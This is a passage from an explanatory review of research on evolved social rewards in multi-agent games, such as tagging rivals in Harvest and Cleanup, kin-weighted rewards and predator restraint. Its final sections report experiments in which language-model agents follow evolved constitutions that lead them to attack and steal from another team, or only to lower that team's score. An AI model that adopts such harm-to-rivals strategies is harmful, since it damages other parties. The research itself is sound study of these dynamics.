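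### Does tagging pay?

Tagging always lowers the tagger's own score at first, but it can still improve the tagger's standing relative to the average of the other agents. In a population of 50, harming a random rival improves the actor's relative standing only if the rival loses more than 49 times as much as the actor. A tag meets this condition because the victim loses 50 times as much as the tagger.

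A tag therefore improves the tagger's standing by only 0.02 points, because the tagger loses 1 point while the average of the other 49 agents falls by 50/49, or 1.02 points.

| Agents in the population | Change in the tagger's standing |
|---|---|
| 5 | +11.5 |
| 10 | +4.6 |
| 50 | +0.02 |
| 51 | 0 |
| 100 | −0.5 |

This calculation leaves out everything that happens after the tag. The gain disappears if the agent also loses more than 0.02 apples on average by stopping to tag. It also disappears if victims tag back more than about once in 2,450 tags, because the original tagger loses 50 points each time.

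An agent also could not easily use tags to push a particular rival below a cut-off. One tag lowered the victim's fitness by only 0.05, because the program averaged fitness over many games. Groups were random, so any given rival appeared in only about one in twelve of an agent's games, and agents could not recognise one another from game to game.

Selection for relative standing thus had little effect on tagging in this population, but it would be much stronger with ten agents. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) found a similar effect of population size in a model of the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Under strong selection, spite became rarer as the population grew.

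### Why agents tagged each other

In Harvest, agents with individual reward networks tagged each other more than agents with shared retrospective networks did. Tagging was much less common in Cleanup.

Frequent tagging is not a reliable sign that selection favours harming rivals. Tagging in Harvest was also more common with prospective reward networks, which seem to have been shared networks selected on the group's total. Every tag lowers such a network's fitness by 51 points, so selection would favour tagging only if it led players to collect enough extra apples to make up for the loss.

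Punishment is a plausible explanation, since a player that loses 50 points whenever it strips a patch bare will learn to leave some apples. The scores in Harvest fit this explanation. Agents with individual networks scored moderately more than those without any, even though fines count against the total, so they must have collected more apples. They also spread their picking over more of the game.

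Tagging might also drive competitors away. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier research on Harvest in which agents learned to tag others with a beam that temporarily removed them from play. With fewer active players, the apples had time to regrow, and the remaining agents could keep picking them. Agents therefore benefited from using the beam even without a reward for a rival's loss.

Rules differ between versions of these games. In the Cleanup of *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), the tagger loses 1 point and the victim loses 50, as before, but the victim is also removed for 25 steps, so an agent could tag a rival just to have more apples for itself. Wang and colleagues describe only a fine, so removal may not explain the tagging in their version.

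The reward networks could help settle the matter. If individual networks had evolved to give agents internal reward when others lost points, tagging would be one of the quickest ways to get it. But Wang and colleagues published the final weights only for shared retrospective networks. Knowing which players the agents tagged would also help. Agents that punish overuse should mostly tag heavy pickers, while agents rewarded for any loss should tag whoever is easiest to hit.

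### What the shared networks rewarded

The shared networks evolved differently in the two games. In Cleanup, one of the output weights v₁ and v₂ ended close to zero, leaving a simple reward for other players' gains. In Harvest, both weights became large but had opposite signs. The biases b₁ and b₂ followed a similar pattern. The weights on individual players were positive but otherwise arbitrary. Groups were random, so there was little reason to treat players differently based on their position on the list.

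Positive and negative weights together can produce a reward that rises and then falls. Suppose x is the weighted sum of the players' recent points, and the network calculates:

u = max(0, x + 4) − 2 · max(0, x − 6)

| Recent points, x | Social reward, u |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 16 | 0 |

An agent with this network benefits when others collect more apples, up to 6, and above that it benefits when they collect fewer. Wang and colleagues suggest that Harvest needed a more complicated reward of this general kind to stop players from taking too many apples. The numbers here are invented, and the real effect depends on which bias goes with which weight.

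If the real networks worked like this one, group selection favoured a reward for other players' losses under some conditions because restraint raises everyone's score. We therefore can't conclude from a negative weight on others' points alone that an agent evolved to harm its rivals.

The hand-written reward raises the same issue because it penalises an agent for having less than others. The agent's reward therefore rises when those ahead of it lose points, yet this reward helped groups to cooperate. In similar games, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) distinguishes the effect of altruistic preferences, which encourage agents to contribute to the public good, from that of fairness preferences, which lead agents to match each other's behaviour.

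### Rewards for helping relatives

Researchers have since designed or evolved several other kinds of social reward. They did not report evolving a reward for other agents' losses in any of the experiments below, though some of the experiments did not allow for one.

In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave each agent a list of genes and a reward that included other agents' points, weighted by the share of genes they had in common. The researchers fixed this rule in advance rather than evolving it. In one test, 64 agents, each with a different combination of six genes, played the Prisoner's Dilemma with one another. The agents learned to cooperate when the cost of helping, divided by its benefit, was less than the share of genes they had in common, as Hamilton's rule predicts.

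The share of genes in common can't be negative, so these agents could be indifferent to a stranger but never gain from its losses. Hamilton's later idea, measuring relatedness against the population average, would change this. The average agent in this population shares half its genes with any given agent. The relative measure is then:

relatedness = (share of genes in common − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2)

Two agents that share one gene in six have a relatedness of −2/3, so each would gain two-thirds of a point for every point the other lost. Of the 63 other agents, 22 would have a negative weight. Whether such a reward includes hostility therefore depends on the baseline the designer chooses. Rosseau and colleagues propose evolving populations in a richer world, where they expect distantly related agents to fight over scarce food, but they have not yet tested this.

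Agents can also learn to reward one another for selfish reasons. Suppose one player must pull a lever, losing 1 point, before another can leave through a door and get 10 points. If the second player gives the first 2 points for pulling the lever, the first ends up with 1 point and the second with 8. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, trained agents to give such rewards by measuring how each reward changed the recipient's later behaviour. In Cleanup, these agents divided the work almost optimally without group selection. They learned which rewards to give during ordinary training, so the result does not show which rewards evolution would favour.

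### Rewards evolved by birth and death

In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) evolved rewards without ranking agents. Their simulated prey and predators used energy, reproduced when they had enough of it, and died of hunger, old age or predation. Each agent inherited four reward weights, for eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators. The weights started near zero, and mutations could change their signs.

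Newborns inherited these weights but not their parents' networks, so they had to learn everything from scratch. This meant a weight could not spread just because it was passed on with a well-trained network, though it could still spread because it was passed on with another weight that was useful.

In most runs under the default conditions, prey evolved a positive reward for seeing other prey, which encouraged them to form groups. When food grew back more slowly, more prey evolved a negative reward. In a version with pitfalls instead of predators, the reward for seeing other agents became negative in all five analysed runs. Two other runs had ended in extinction.

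Of these results, this one is the closest to an evolved dislike of competitors, but the agents dislike being near any other agent, whether it is thriving or starving. An agent loses internal reward when another is nearby and can avoid the loss by turning away. Prey could not attack one another, so the experiment gave them little opportunity to harm others at a loss to themselves.

Predators also faced a dilemma like the one in Harvest, because catching too many prey leaves none for later. When predators had large mouths, which made hunting easier, they often evolved a negative reward for eating. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this may have kept them from exhausting their food supply. In one run, predators had high rewards for eating and seeing prey just before they died out. The researchers analysed that run separately, so the main comparison includes only populations that survived. This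 makes restraint look more common than it would if extinct populations were counted.

### Copying successful language-model strategies

*OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested recent language models in open-ended versions of Cleanup and Harvest, and none fully resolved either game's dilemma. Some agents relied on others to clean. The researchers suggest that agents may credit their apples to harvesting alone, and overlook the team's cleaning, because they see only their own rewards.

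*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied which strategies spread when users copy one another. Three language models wrote strategies for three games, with instructions to be either selfish or concerned for the group. In a simulated population of 512 users, each user compared its score with a random other user's, and was more likely to copy that user's model and instruction if that user had scored higher.

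One game multiplies contributions to a common pot and shares them equally. In another, at least half the group must contribute to avert a disaster, and in the third, a resource recovers only if players restrain themselves. The table gives the share of users with group-minded instructions after 2,000 rounds of copying, and welfare on a scale from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Group-minded, groups of 4 | Group-minded, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
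|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pot | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection, in which groups of cooperators can earn so much that others copy their members. If half the population is group-minded, about one in sixteen random groups of four consists entirely of group-minded users, while a random group of 64 almost never does.

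However, players also lose less by cooperating in small groups. In the common-pot game, a player who contributes 1 point gets back 2/4, or 0.5, in a group of four, but only 2/64, or 0.03, in a group of 64. Random changes alone would keep about half the users group-minded. Only the shared-resource game with groups of four ended above that level, so in the other cases selection still worked against cooperation, though less strongly in small groups.

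These strategies could not take a loss themselves in order to hurt a particular player. The experiment shows that selfishness can spread under individual selection, but it does not test whether this kind of harm would spread too.

### Selecting for a lead over the other side

Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing relative fitness directly in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*. They evolved "constitutions", lists of plain-language rules that language-model agents follow. A language model proposed changes to the rules, and a program selected among the results.

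In one game, two teams of three agents gather resources for separate building projects. Agents can also attack and steal. A team's score depends on its own progress and survival, with a penalty for attacks on teammates but none for attacks on the other team.

The blue team used a fixed set of cooperative rules from an earlier study, *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026). In that study, all the agents shared one constitution, much as Wang's players shared a reward network. Agents with the evolved rules took no aggressive actions, whereas 33.6% of actions were aggressive under a zero-sum constitution. Another constitution also produced no aggression, so evolution was not needed to prevent it.

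The red team started with zero-sum rules. When Kumar and colleagues selected these rules by the team's own score, the team became more productive instead of more hostile. Its score rose from 0.48 to 0.60 in seven generations and then stayed between 0.49 and 0.60. The two teams' scores were almost uncorrelated.

They then selected the red team on its score minus the blue team's. With only two teams, harm should pay whenever the other side loses more than the attacker. The paper lists scores for seven of the 30 generations, from which the red team's own score can be calculated:

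| Red team selected on | Red team's own score | Total for both teams |
|---|---|---|
| Its own score | 0.49 to 0.60 after generation 7 | 1.09 to 1.31 |
| Its lead over the blue team | 0.21 to 0.46 | 0.78 to 1.13 |

The red team's own score was lower under selection on the lead, and the team never overtook the blue team, trailing by 0.27 on average. This is consistent with the red team giving up productive work to fight, though the scores do not record how often it attacked. Each condition was a single run, and the program evaluated each constitution in only two games, so chance could account for part of the difference.

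When both teams evolved to maximise their lead, their scores ended even lower. But scores also collapsed towards zero in pilot runs where both teams evolved to maximise their own scores, so relative selection alone can't explain the low totals.

Kumar and colleagues also selected the red team only for lowering the blue team's score. With two games per evaluation, the red team became good at this by the fifth generation and then got worse. Its rules for productive work also returned, even though nothing rewarded them. With five games per evaluation, the team remained effective for all 30 generations. The extra games measured fitness more accurately, which helped preserve harmful rules that had otherwise been lost by chance.

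The return of productive rules also suggests that the language model tended to write them whatever the goal. PBT's random mutations are not biased towards useful work in this way. The same problem affects Vallinder and Hughes's experiment on cooperation in language models, where changes in behaviour could have come from the way models rewrote strategies rather than from selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points this out and therefore includes a neutral condition, in which strategies change without selection.
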